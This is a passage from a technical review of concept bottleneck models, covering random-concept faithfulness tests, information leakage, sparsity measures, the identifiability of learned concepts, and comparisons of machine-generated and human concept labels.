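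In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) draw the weights of each "concept" at random instead of using words. They then freeze these weights and train only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose towards that of a model without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts increased. Post-hoc CBMs, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs with the same number of concepts were only slightly more accurate. The pattern was the same on the bird photographs.

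### How a classifier undoes random concepts

A small invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network describes each skin lesion with three features, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the third always equals the sum of the other two. A black-box classifier computes a melanoma score from them:

z = 2a₁ − 3a₂ + a₃

Now insert a bottleneck with two concepts, named after Roman law and given arbitrary weights:

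emperors = a₁ − 2a₂ + a₃

magistrate = 2a₂ − a₃

For a lesion with features (2, 1, 3), the black box gives z = 4 − 3 + 3 = 4. The concept scores are 3 for "emperors" and −1 for "magistrate". A final classifier that subtracts the "magistrate" score from the "emperors" score also gives 3 − (−1) = 4.

The CBM matches the black box exactly for every lesion. Because a₃ = a₁ + a₂, the features can be recovered from the concept scores as a₁ = emperors + magistrate and a₂ = emperors + 2 × magistrate. Substituting these into the black-box formula gives z = emperors − magistrate. The CBM therefore has the same accuracy as the black box, and it explains this lesion's score as 3 points from "emperors" and 1 point from a negative score for "magistrate".

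Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general version. Suppose that a network's activations, a, have d numbers but vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where the columns of U are those directions and z is the position along them. (In the example, d = 3 and m = 2.) The bottleneck computes K random concept scores, c = σ(Pa), where P is a matrix of random weights and σ is any function that can be reversed. The original classifier has weights W_g. The following final classifier then reproduces its predictions exactly, as long as K is at least m:

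h(c) = softmax(W_g · U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c))

From right to left, σ⁻¹ reverses the function σ, (PU)⁺, the pseudoinverse of PU, solves for the position z, U turns z back into the original activations, and W_g classifies them as before. Training only has to find weights that have the same effect as this formula.

Real activations do not lie exactly in a flat subspace, so Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an extension of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to curved sets. Under the original lemma, projecting a finite set of high-dimensional points onto enough random directions leaves the distance between every pair almost unchanged, and the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Images that were far apart therefore stay far apart, and a flexible enough classifier can still separate them. In the extended version, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion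 to m but only with the logarithm of d, so a network with thousands of activations may need far fewer random concepts than activations.

They also checked this experimentally by training a decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a result that does not require activations to vary in only a few directions. They considered a linear classifier with weights w on d features, and asked how well another linear classifier could imitate it using k random concepts. The expected squared error, E(k), satisfies

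E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features.

M-CBM has 2,648 concepts, more than the 2,048 features of the ImageNet network behind it, so random concepts would be enough to match the black box if the final classifier could use all of them freely. For birds, 278 random concepts for 512 features would cut the error bound by 54%. For skin lesions, 73 random concepts for 2,048 features would cut it by only 4%, although the true error could be much smaller than the bound if the activations vary in few directions.

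The same explanation applies to concepts made of words, because each phrase's CLIP vector is a direction, just as a random vector is. A long list of irrelevant phrases provides many different directions, and the image's scores along them can together preserve most of the information in the image vector.

### Limiting how many concepts count

In the Roman-law example, the final classifier needs both concepts. If it can use only "emperors", it can no longer recover z. Srivastava and colleagues generalise this idea into a measure called the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

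NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the final classifier) / (number of classes)

They compare models at the same NEC, usually five. For 200 bird species, an NEC of five allows the classifier 1,000 nonzero weights. Without that limit, M-CBM's 278 bird concepts would give it 55,600.

De Santis and colleagues object that, with three classes, an NEC of five allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, even if one class contains very different images, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field. They propose counting the concepts that contribute to each decision. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average number of concepts needed to reach 95% of the total contribution, counting from the largest down.

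One of their bird examples shows how the count works. M-CBM identifies a great grey shrike mainly from "black mask across eyes", which contributes 4.64. The next four concepts contribute 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the rest add up to about zero. The total is therefore about 8.52, and 95% of that is 8.09. The first three concepts reach 7.99 and the fourth brings the sum to 8.29, so the count for this decision is four.

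Label-free CBM and M-CBM have similar accuracy on the bird photographs when averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, at 71.1% and 74.2%. With a limit of five, M-CBM still gets 73.7%, but label-free CBM drops to 58.1%. Much of label-free CBM's accuracy on birds therefore depends on adding up many small contributions, which a reader would miss by looking only at its top five concepts.

A limit on the number of concepts does not help if one concept can identify the class by itself. VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues introduced together with NEC, has this problem. They report that it beats earlier methods by 4 to 51 points at an NEC of five. But in De Santis and colleagues' test, VLG-CBM did just as well with "bird pizza" and other random phrases at an even tighter limit, so its lead is not evidence of better concepts.

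De Santis and colleagues then removed the class lists and had the detector check every concept on every bird photograph. Accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and tighter limits on the number of concepts per prediction began to reduce it, as they should. Real concepts now did better than random ones, but only slightly and only under tight limits. M-CBM had a clearer advantage over random words at limits of three to five concepts, but this disappeared by about ten. Random words still gave much higher accuracy than chance, even under tight limits. De Santis and colleagues accept that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

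### Fewer concepts, or a different architecture

AnyBottle reduces the vocabulary itself. It uses 34 concepts for ten easy classes, so there are far fewer scores from which to rebuild the network's activations, and a person can inspect them all. Stammer and colleagues tested how much their selection procedure matters by choosing SAE patterns at random. On the ten easy classes, random selection also matched the teacher but needed about 185 patterns. On skin lesions, with a similar number of concepts, random selection fell 11.7 points short of the teacher, while the full procedure fell 2.2 points short.

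Choosing patterns carefully therefore has a real effect on a hard task. However, this control is milder than using concepts from Roman law, because even a randomly chosen SAE pattern responds to something in the images. A small vocabulary can also be little more than a list of the classes. For tasks with many classes, Stammer and colleagues allow the selection to start with one class-specific pattern per class. They argue that a coarse concept is acceptable when the task requires only a coarse distinction. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to, but a clinician who hopes to correct individual signs of melanoma would gain little from a concept that amounts to "melanoma".

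*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the problem to the architecture. In label-free CBM, one matrix turns image features into concept scores and another turns the scores into classes. Multiplying the two gives a single matrix, so the model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier. The paper proposes putting a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor. With this change, random strings did about 25 points worse than relevant concepts on the 100 ImageNet classes.

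That is a large improvement in sensitivity to the vocabulary, but the nonlinear step also reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88% to 82%. Training the model to imitate a black-box classifier recovered about three points. The random strings still gave roughly 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 1%. A nonlinear step does not guarantee this sensitivity in general, because the construction by Schmalwasser and colleagues can include one if the final classifier is flexible enough to reverse it.

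*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with its own concepts. Because no step has access to all the scores, random concepts should be harder to combine. With random concepts, the hierarchical model reached only 75% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, well below an ordinary CBM with the same number of random concepts. Merging parts of the hierarchy, so that each step had more concepts available, made random concepts more useful again.

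Detecting an irrelevant vocabulary before training would save compute. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes an entropy check, which converts the 100 highest concept scores for an image to probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread. A relevant vocabulary should have a few concepts that stand out, and so a low entropy. The maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. With a recent vision-language model called SAIL, GPT-3's vocabulary for the ImageNet photographs scored 3.66 and Roman law scored 4.50. The check fails with CLIP, on which many annotation-free methods depend. Both vocabularies scored 4.48, and on the bird photographs Roman law scored slightly better than the human-written attributes, 4.42 against 4.46.

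### What an accuracy figure can settle

If a CBM is much less accurate than a black box on the same network, its vocabulary omits something the task requires, its scores are too inaccurate, or its final classifier is too restricted. High accuracy is informative when a random vocabulary of the same size, under the same limits, does much worse. M-CBM passes this test on birds at three to five concepts per prediction, which is evidence that its vocabulary contains information about the species that a random vocabulary lacks.

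Passing the random-concept test does not show that the concepts have the right names. If only the names "streaks" and "dots" were swapped in the melanoma model, its predictions and accuracy would stay the same, but its explanations would be wrong.

Results from De Santis and colleagues show that task accuracy can depend only loosely on the quality of the concepts. They rebuilt M-CBM using an open-source model, InternVL3.5, instead of GPT-4.1 to name and label concepts. On birds, the area under the ROC curve for concept predictions fell from 0.90 to 0.74, but task accuracy, averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, fell only from 74.2% to 74.0%. On ImageNet, concept prediction fell by a similar amount and task accuracy fell by about five points. They suggest that leakage may make up for poor concepts more easily on birds, because separating 200 species takes less information than separating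 1,000 varied classes. They scored each version against labels from its own annotating model, so the concept prediction scores measure how consistently the concepts could be learned, not whether the labels were right.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a starker mismatch on synthetic images with known concepts, where models with badly wrong concepts still classified almost perfectly.

Leakage can also occur with human concept labels, and it could account for part of the 73.75% that the CBM trained on crowd workers' labels gets. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* calls its separate training of concepts and classifier a "zero-leakage protocol", but Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in the digit example under the same kind of training. Human labels do add an independent record of which birds have, say, a yellow belly, so anyone can check the model's concept scores against it.

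## What theory says about learning concepts without labels

A concept found without labels can fail to match anything people recognise because the method was poor or the dataset was too small. It can also fail because the data do not contain enough information to single out the right concepts, and then neither a better method nor more data would help. Concepts are identifiable if only one set of them fits the data. Theorists usually count two sets as the same if they differ only in the order or scale of their concepts.

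### Rotating two concepts

Suppose that two factors determine how a skin lesion looks: the amount of streaks, s, and the amount of dots, d. They vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new factors:

a = (s + d) / √2

b = (d − s) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Roughly, a measures how much the lesion has of streaks and dots combined, and b measures how far dots outweigh streaks. How common a lesion is depends only on s² + d², which equals a² + b², so a and b are also independent, with the same normal distributions. They also keep all the information in s and d, because s = (a − b)/√2 and d = (a + b)/√2.

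A model that describes lesions by a and b can therefore explain the photographs, and how often each kind occurs, exactly as well as a model that uses s and d. But a and b each mix streaks with dots, so if streaks go from 0 to 2 while dots stay at 0, a goes from 0 to 1.41 and b goes from 0 to −1.41. More unlabelled photographs would not help choose between the two models, because both predict the same photographs.

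Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Whenever two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution generate the data, infinitely many other sets of factors fit equally well, and in these sets every new factor depends on every old one. This holds even if the original factors are not normal. If they are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back.

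Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method then needs a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that preference has to suit the data.

The sparsity penalty in an SAE is one such preference. In this example, a value of 0 means no streaks or no dots, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values. For a lesion with one unit of streaks and no dots, the penalty is 1 with s and d but 1.41 with a and b, so it favours the original concepts. For a lesion with one unit of each, the penalty is 2 with s and d but still 1.41 with a and b. If streaks and dots usually appear together, the penalty therefore favours merging them.

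Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such preferences work. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones without labels. The models were variational autoencoders, a different kind of network from SAEs, so the percentages may not carry over. A developer who trains several SAEs without labels still needs a way to choose between them.

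The theorem covers learning from inputs alone, so it does not apply to machine-labelled concepts. CLIP's training captions already link words to pictures. Experiments are needed to test whether CLIP learned the right meaning of "streaks" from those captions.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Most CBMs trained without concept labels still have task labels. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that these task labels often fail to rule out the wrong concepts.

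In one of their examples, a model classifies the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. The intended concepts are the two digits, and the developer supplies the correct rule for the final step, which is to add the concepts and check whether the result is odd. Suppose the model assigns 0 to every even digit and 1 to every odd digit. Given a 7 and a 4, it adds 1 and 0 to get 1, and correctly outputs "odd". Its answer is right for every pair, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd, even though it assigns the same concept to different digits, such as 3 and 7.

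In a reasoning shortcut, a model gets the right answers from the wrong concepts. An ordinary CBM also has to learn the final rule, which allows more shortcuts. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

Some tasks have no shortcuts. If the model has to output the sum itself and is given the rule that it should add its two concepts, a pair of 3s must produce 6. If it reads both images the same way, it must read each as 3. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on this task and two others, without concept labels or a given rule. They scored the answers and the concepts with F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

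| Task | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Sorting images of simple objects by a logical rule | 0.99 | 0.19 |

They also prove that if a task has no shortcuts that map each true concept value to a single learned value, then any model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to reordering and relabelling. The proof assumes that the input shows every concept unambiguously, that the concepts fully determine the answer, and that the final classifier gains nothing from spreading probability over several concept values.

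These assumptions suit clean digits better than clinical photographs, where hair can hide streaks and two lesions with the same visible signs can have different diagnoses. Checking that a task has no shortcuts requires knowing the true concepts and how they determine the answer. A yes-or-no diagnosis looks more like the odd-or-even task than the addition task, because it gives little information about which signs a lesion has. Training on several tasks that share concepts can rule out some shortcuts, but suitable tasks may be hard to find.

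A common alternative is to reward concepts for being informative. BotCL does this for digits by requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts. On the odd-or-even task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that reconstruction did not improve the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which rewards a model for treating altered copies of an image alike, stopped the model from merging different digits but did not make the concepts more accurate.

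### Assumptions that make recovery possible

Ruling out the rotated solution requires further information about how concepts relate to something observable. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from a language model's behavior. In the paper's main example, the model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Its answers divide people into four groups: those in high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and those in low-income occupations. The concepts to recover are gender and occupation.

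The key assumption is that, for each concept, some pair of groups differs in that concept alone, so changing only that concept can move a biography from one group to the other. For example, changing gender moves an accountant from the third group to the second. In a rotated solution, the same move would change both concepts, so the training objective penalises that solution. Goyal and colleagues prove that their method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if this assumption holds and the log-probability of each behaviour is a linear function of the concepts.

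They tested this with real biographies and simulated answers that satisfied the assumption. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, their method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, which measures whether each learned feature captures at most one true concept. A version trained to reconstruct its input and predict the behaviour, but without the sparsity assumption, scored 0.05. The two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49, and SAE features picked using the true concepts scored at most 0.76. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because the SAEs were not trained to predict these groups.

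The method needs no concept labels, but someone has to group the model's behaviour, by hand or by clustering its output probabilities. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify on real data. The invented melanoma classifier violates it. That model flags a clear lesion when either streaks or dots are added, so with only two classes, no pair of groups isolates either concept. A classifier with many finer diagnoses would be more likely to have such pairs.

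*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) relies on comparing classes to identify concepts. Suppose sharks are sleek ocean predators, while turtles have shells and live in the ocean. Comparing the two separates "predator" and "sleek body", which only sharks have, from "ocean", which they share, but it cannot separate "predator" from "sleek body". Adding a sleek fish that eats only plants would help, because "predator" would then be the only concept that neither of the other two classes has.

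Their condition, structural diversity, requires that for every concept that depends on the class, there is a set of classes in which exactly one has that concept and the others together have all the remaining ones. To isolate "ocean", the data would need land animals that between them are predators, sleek and shelled. If this condition and some technical ones hold, the data determine each of these concepts up to order and a reversible change of scale. If structural diversity fails for some concepts, the method may still recover others.

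The 200 bird species might come close to meeting this condition, since they combine colours and shapes in many ways. Zheng and colleagues say it fails for dog breeds if every breed is defined by overlapping traits such as "barks" and "furry". Two other assumptions are harder to accept for medical images. The image must determine all the concepts, and concepts that depend on the class must be independent of each other within a class. Streaks and dots would break the second assumption if both became more common as a melanoma progressed. Concepts that do not vary with the class, such as lighting, need further conditions before the method can separate them from each other.

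Their evidence from real images is limited to visual inspection. When they varied one learned concept at a time, the reconstructed pullovers appeared to change in sleeve length or shoulder width. They did not compare these concepts with human labels.

Another approach uses several datasets, called environments, in which the concepts are distributed differently. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, show that concepts a model represents linearly can be identified from sufficiently varied datasets. The variation has to involve the concepts of interest, and photographs from several clinics might not qualify because the clinics could also differ in cameras and patients.

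For linear models, having many tasks is not enough to identify individual concepts. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers tasks that weight the same few concepts differently. With enough varied tasks, the data determine the space that the concepts span, but they determine the concepts themselves only up to rotation. In the lesion example, the tasks would reveal the plane containing streaks and dots, but a and b would describe that plane just as well as streaks and dots do.

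Results for text also depend on strong assumptions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that discrete concepts are identifiable if a particular hierarchy of hidden choices generates the text. The proof starts with the words, groups those that depend on the same choice, and then merges combinations that predict the same things. It is unclear whether ordinary writing has this structure. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives guarantees for discrete concepts learned through next-word prediction, but describes theoretical understanding of the problem as still limited.

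### True factors and human concepts

All these theorems are about recovering the factors that generated the data, but Marconato and colleagues argue that those factors may differ from the concepts a person uses. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not name, but they can easily judge its redness. A colour-blind person may not see a difference in wavelength that affected the image. A method could therefore recover the true factors perfectly without producing concepts that a person would recognise.

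Separating the factors is not enough, even if people understand them. Suppose a learned concept depends only on the number of streaks, but its value is 2 for no streaks, 0 for one, 3 for two and 1 for three. A clinician could not tell from a higher value whether there were more streaks. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require the learned value to either only rise or only fall as the human concept increases. The guarantee from Bortolotti and colleagues does not ensure this, because it allows any relabelling of a concept's values.

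A recovered concept also has no name. Marconato and colleagues compare naming to giving a person one knob for each of their own concepts and letting them see which learned concept responds to each knob. In practice, this means finding or making examples known to have the human concept. Bortolotti and colleagues, for instance, had to match learned concepts to human labels before they could score them. So even when theory guarantees recovery, naming usually still requires some human judgement, though it may take far fewer labels than training would.

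### What labels leave open

Full concept labels rule out the digit shortcut, because the model has to tell a 3 from a 7, but they do not guarantee that it learns the right final rule. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues excluded from training all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then get every training answer right by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, a rule that fails on the missing pairs. With every concept labelled, F1 for the answers was 0.97 on the kinds of pairs seen in training but 0.40 on the missing kind. The latter score rose to 0.97 when they also trained the final classifier directly on correct concepts and answers.

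Labels do not keep other information out of the concept scores either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this leakage to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. For example, if any positive score means "streaks present", a network can score lesions with streaks 2 on light skin and 5 on dark skin and still match every label.

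They measured how much information the scores carry about factors outside the concept list, beyond what the true concepts carry. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the scores of a labelled CBM removed 18% of the uncertainty about factors relevant to the task, such as wall colour, compared with 46% for an ordinary network. The CBM's scores also removed 21% of the uncertainty about a factor unrelated to the task. Concept accuracy was 100%, so that measure did not detect the problem.

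To fix this, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each score towards a value set by its label, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". At its strongest, the penalty removed all the measured leakage on Shapes3D, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30% because the concepts alone could not determine the answer. On the bird photographs, it reduced the measured leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and task accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. Giving up accuracy to reduce leakage is reasonable for an auditor, but less so for someone who mainly wants correct diagnoses.

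The penalty depends on the labels being right. With machine labels, it would pull the scores towards those labels, including the wrong ones. If a VLM regularly labels hairs as streaks, a model trained this way could have a streaks score that responds to hair, even with no leakage beyond those labels.

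## Machine labels compared with expert labels

To find out how often machine labels are wrong, Debole and colleagues used three models to label images from three datasets that people had already labelled with the same list of concepts. They then trained CBMs on the machine labels and on the human labels, and compared what the CBMs had learned.

The first dataset is the photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with one object in a plain room. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 attributes, such as "bangs" and "wearing lipstick". One attribute is the person's gender, which the model has to predict from the other 39.

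Debole and colleagues call the reference labels expert annotations, which overstates the expertise involved. Crowd workers labelled the birds, the program that drew the Shapes3D scenes supplied their true values, and labelling bangs in CelebA takes no training. Some CelebA attributes, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so a machine label that differs from the human one is not always a mistake. The study doesn't measure how often two people agree on a label, so it is unclear how high a machine could reasonably score.

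### How good the labels are

The labellers were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" labels that match the human ones. Recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the labeller finds. Both are averages over all concepts.

| Labeller | Shapes3D: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall |
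|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

CLIP returns a similarity score rather than a yes or no, so Debole and colleagues used human labels from a small part of the test set to fit a cut-off for each concept. A developer without human labels could not do this. For Shapes3D, the researchers also relied on each object having only one colour, and accepted CLIP's highest-scoring option in each group. Picking an option at random would give a recall of about 0.12, so CLIP's recall of 0.30 is better than guessing but far too low for training a model.

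The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising because its concepts are simple. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images are unlike anything in the labellers' training data, since that data must have included words such as "red" and "cube" many times. If they are right, a labeller trained on many examples of a concept can still fail on an unfamiliar kind of image, such as a close-up of skin through a dermatologist's magnifier.

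### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

The published scores for the trained models need some care to interpret. Both the 2025 version of the study and the 2026 journal version describe their measure of concept accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. Yet ten of the twelve scores for machine-labelled models are below 0.5, including 0.31 for label-free CBM on Shapes3D. On the usual scale, that would mean the model tends to rank images without a concept above images with it. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues report 0.72 for the same method on the same dataset.

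The lower numbers may be areas under a precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores only the share of examples that have the concept (14% to 22% in these datasets). This explanation is speculative, but the earlier column cannot be read as ordinary ROC scores in any case. The table below uses the later figures. Each cell gives the F1 score for the final answer, then the area under the ROC curve for the concepts.

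| Dataset | CBM with human labels | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.68 |
| CelebA | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 |
| Birds | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.27, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.51, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.50 |

On CelebA, all three machine-labelled models predict gender slightly better than the CBM with human labels, although they predict the concepts much less accurately. On birds, Label-free CBM identifies species almost as well as the human-labelled model, even though its concept scores are slightly worse than guesses. As in the random-concept tests, scores that don't match their concept names can still carry information the underlying network has learned about the species.

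Derma, the skin-lesion dataset, is the only one of the four that specialists labelled. Debole and colleagues included it as a hard case because CLIP's features separate skin lesions poorly. Its seven concepts are diagnoses, and the task is to classify the lesion as malignant or benign. It therefore tests whether a labeller can recognise a named disease rather than detect visual features such as streaks or dots. VLG-CBM's concept scores were no better than guessing, the other two did little better, and on this dataset the final answers suffered as well.

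Using a fixed vocabulary lowered the task scores for some methods. The original bird models had 370 concepts for label-free CBM, 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo, compared with 112 here. Debole and colleagues think that larger vocabularies let more information about the answer pass through the concepts, which agrees with the experiments on random concepts. LaBo was also at a disadvantage on birds because it was the only model whose image network had not been trained on them.

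The columns also differ in the networks used, as well as in the label source. On Shapes3D and CelebA, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM build on CLIP's fixed features, while the human-labelled CBM adjusts an ordinary image network to the concepts, which may explain some of the gap in concept accuracy. The CBM trained on LLaVA's labels gives a fairer comparison because its concept predictor uses the same kind of network as the human-labelled one. With LLaVA's labels instead of human ones, task F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.54 on Shapes3D but only from 0.69 to 0.66 on birds, and it stayed at 0.95 on CelebA.

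Human labels did not consistently improve calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the concepts scored at 0.8 are present. Even a model that almost always ranks lesions with streaks above lesions without them can give a clinician a misleading percentage. Debole and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the predictions by score and adding up the differences between scores and outcomes, so 0 is ideal. Across the four datasets, the human-labelled CBM had errors between 0.32 and 0.41, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM had errors between 0.14 and 0.42, and LaBo's errors were 0.77 or above. Label-free CBM had the lowest error, 0.14, on skin lesions, where its concepts were barely better than guesses, so good calibration does not make a concept useful.

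### Leakage and entanglement

Debole and colleagues used three further measures to look for problems that concept accuracy misses.

Their leakage measure asks how well concepts that should say little about the answer can predict it. They sort the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers, one on the human labels for the first ℓ concepts and one on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's. Then

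LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k · Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the human labels, so that the highest possible value is 1.

In an invented example, a model has three concepts. As the concepts are added, human labels give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the model's scores give 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, so the sum is 0.50. The average F1 from human labels is 0.67, so Z is 0.33 and LEAK is 0.50 / (3 × 0.33), or about 0.5. This means the model's scores achieved half of the possible improvement over the human labels.

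Debole and colleagues checked the measure on simulated concepts. It was 0.02 or less for random scores and noisy copies of the true concepts, and between 0.58 and 0.96 for scores that contained the answer, depending on how much noise hid the answer.

For disentanglement, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict each true concept from all the learned scores. They record how often the trees rely on learned score i when predicting true concept j, and convert these counts into shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each learned score. The disentanglement of score i is

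Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ

With four concepts, a "streaks" score is rated 1 if the trees use it only to predict streaks, 0.5 if they use it equally for streaks and dots, and 0 if they use it equally for all four. A model's overall rating is a weighted average of its scores' ratings.

The table gives leakage, then disentanglement. Low leakage and high disentanglement are better.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
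|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18, 0.99 | 0.41, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.75 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.99, 0.39 | 0.02, 0.27 |
| CLIP, in LaBo | 0.81, 0.28 | 0.42, 0.28 | 0.01, 0.18 |
| CLIP, in label-free CBM | 0.64, 0.28 | 0.53, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.19 |
| Grounding DINO, in VLG-CBM | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.92, 0.21 | 0.02, 0.60 |

Human labels gave the best disentanglement on every dataset, each time by a large margin over LLaVA, which uses the same kind of network. In the models trained on CLIP's scores for Shapes3D, "green object" also responded to green and lime floors and walls, and hardly any score contained information about the object's shape. CLIP seems to detect that something in the scene is green without identifying what. In a skin lesion, the same weakness could mix up the colour of a veil with the colour of the surrounding skin.

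Some concepts, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, do occur together, and a faithful model should reflect that. The impurity measure allows for this by also training forests to predict the human labels from each other. It then sums the squared differences between the two sets of importances, so only correlations that differ from those in the human labels raise the score. Human-labelled models scored 0.08 to 0.13, where 0 is best, and machine-labelled models scored 0.10 to 0.20.

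The leakage results are less clear. The human-labelled CBM leaks on all three datasets, and on CelebA it leaks about as much as LaBo, mostly through the concepts "big lips" and "bald". On birds, the machine-labelled models leak less than the human-labelled one. But Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor final answers automatically looks good on this measure, because it cannot outdo the human labels. VLG-CBM has leakage of 0.06 on Shapes3D but a task score close to guessing, and LaBo has leakage of 0.01 on birds but a task F1 of 0.27, so neither leakage figure is evidence of clean concepts. The measure is also hard to interpret for birds because it orders concepts by their correlation with the answer, and the 200 species have no natural numerical order.

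Across all 75 trained models, leakage tended to rise with task F1 (rank correlation 0.64, or 0.97 on birds alone). Concept accuracy and disentanglement had a correlation of 0.86. The 75 models are five repeats of each of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so they provide much less evidence than 75 independent models would.

The two highest leakage scores, both on CelebA, came from LLaVA and VLG-CBM, possibly because the image's class influenced their concept labels. Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA a prompt that first names the class, which for CelebA is the person's gender, and then asks about a concept. If LLaVA relied on gender when asked about lipstick or a necklace, its labels would contain the answer the CBM is supposed to predict. VLG-CBM in its original form also uses the class when labelling. The study does not test this explanation.

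### Why the detector does so well on birds

Grounding DINO's bird labels are the clear exception. They have 0.97 precision and 0.90 recall, and a CBM trained on them predicts the human labels almost as well as one trained on the human labels. The same detector's precision was only 0.18 on Shapes3D and 0.56 on CelebA. It would be odd if it could recognise a "buff nape" on a small bird much more reliably than eyeglasses or a hat on a celebrity.

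The class-by-class labelling that Srivastava and colleagues use could account for this. With 200 species, the list for a bird's known species rules out most wrong answers before the detector processes the photograph. The other two datasets have only two classes, so their lists rule out far fewer.

Debole and colleagues do not say whether they kept this step. If they did, they had to decide which of the 112 concepts belonged on each species' list. They could have used a language model for this, but the human labels were the most convenient source. Using those would have made the machine labels depend on the human annotation they were supposed to avoid.

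The reference labels may also favour a labeller that knows the species. Koh and colleagues reduced the bird attributes to 112 and gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If the comparison used those labels, a labeller could score perfectly by knowing the species and its usual plumage, without examining the individual bird.

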